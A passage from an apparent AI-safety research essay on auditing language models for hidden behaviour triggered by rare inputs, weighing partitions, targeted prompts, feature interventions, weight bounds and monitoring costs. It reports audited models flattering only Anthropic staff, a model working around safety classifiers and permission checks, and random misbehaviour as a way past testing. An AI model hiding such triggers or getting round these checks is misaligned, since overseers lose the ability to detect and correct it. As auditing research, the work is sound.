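Current white-box tools have a similar weakness. In AuditBench, the sparse autoencoder and two other tools read activations from 50 generic prompts, and those prompts would almost certainly not trigger the pathway.

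### Tests that don't depend on frequency

An auditor doesn't have to rely on random inputs to find pathways that bypass a Markov blanket. The auditor can choose inputs that make a rare situation common, intervene to activate a pathway directly, or inspect the weights, which are visible in the model's files even if no input has activated the pathway. These methods may differ in how well they find a pathway that is active on only one input in a million.

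Targeted inputs work if the auditor can roughly guess the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a request to move money out of a charity's account, and one in 100 prompts about unusual payments contains such a request. The chance that 500 of these prompts would all miss it is only about 0.7 per cent. If the trigger is instead an arbitrary string of six lower-case letters, there are about 309 million possibilities, and 100,000 different guesses would cover 0.03 per cent of them.

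Some models in AuditBench gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. Plain chat rarely revealed this, and no white-box tool helped. But when the auditing agent had a model write messages from many users, some of those users claimed to work at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. This method needed no partition, but it worked partly because the training data contained many such users.

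Interventions also have a search problem. If a sparse autoencoder has 32,768 features at one layer, an analyst can switch on each one in 32,768 runs per prompt. To find a pathway that opens only when two features are active together, the analyst would have to test every pair, which would take about 537 million runs. Testing every set of three would take almost six trillion. A good guess about which features matter would greatly shorten the search, with or without a Markov blanket. The analyst would also have to check that some real input can produce the combination.

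Weights can rule a pathway out. Suppose a ReLU reads 100 activations that always lie between 0 and 1. Half of its weights are 0.1, half are −0.1, and its bias is −6. The weighted sum plus bias is at most 5 − 6 = −1, so the unit is always off. If the bias is −4, the maximum is 1, and the unit might turn on. But this requires an extreme combination of activations, and the unit's weights alone don't show whether any text produces it. Most pathways in a large dense network would probably be uncertain in this way, because these bounds get looser with each layer.

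The reply is correct about frequency, but finding a rare pathway still depends on knowing where to look or what to try, except when weight inspection can prove that a route is closed. A partition could direct that inspection to the connections that cross a boundary, which is practical if there are few. Inspecting only those connections would miss a pathway that lies entirely inside one module.

A model might also behave badly at random, without a trigger. Anthropic tested this by instructing models to take a harmless action 1 per cent of the time. Mythos 5.1 never took the action in 4,000 samples when it had to supply its own randomness. With a random identifier in the prompt, it sometimes took the action, but less than 1 per cent of the time. This suggests that the strategy is difficult for models, although zero out of 4,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 1,300. A hidden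 trigger avoids this difficulty because the input determines when the behaviour occurs.

Monitoring a model in use can find behaviour too rare to show up in testing beforehand. Anthropic's internal monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions. But it finds such actions only after they have happened, and only if the monitor recognises them.

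### Cost and likely yield

Auditors have limited budgets, so a partition is worth using only if it helps more than other uses of the same effort. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), which audited 163 models with planted biases, the auditing agent had 15 turns, and each request for a white-box readout used two. In that setup, a tool that supplies modules would have to be more useful than two further questions to the model.

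Testing blankets by intervention would take much more compute than a typical audit. Suppose an analyst tests ten candidate modules, each with 1,000 base inputs and 100 settings of the outside. That takes a million runs, or a billion tokens if each input is 1,000 tokens long, in addition to the search for candidates. An investigator in AuditBench writes 25,000 tokens, not counting the target's replies. The analyst could reuse the partition in later audits of the same model, but an update to the model might make it invalid.

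A partition would probably help only a little in finding hidden behaviour. On AuditBench, generated prompts and raw text continuation raised the success rate by 22.5 points over plain chat, while white-box tools raised it by 6.7 points in the most favourable group and lowered it in others. Agents often failed to act on good evidence they already had, and a map of modules would give them another output to interpret. In a dense model, the modules' interfaces would also be so large that the map would exclude very little.

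A partition is more useful for showing that something is absent, since questioning a model can never show that information can't take a particular route through it. Auditing games don't measure this benefit because they reward auditors for finding a secret, not for correctly ruling one out.

An experiment could test whether a blanket partition helps agents audit a model. Researchers could plant secrets in some models with sparse or separable wiring, including secrets that only rare triggers reveal, and leave other models without any. One group of agents would receive a blanket partition, another would receive a random partition with parts of the same sizes, and a third would use the same budget to chat with the model. With 896 runs per group, as in AuditBench, the standard error of the difference between two success rates near 35 per cent would be about 2.3 points, or more if runs on the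 same model tend to have similar outcomes. The experiment should also count how often agents wrongly declare a model safe, because a partition that looks clean could make that mistake more likely.
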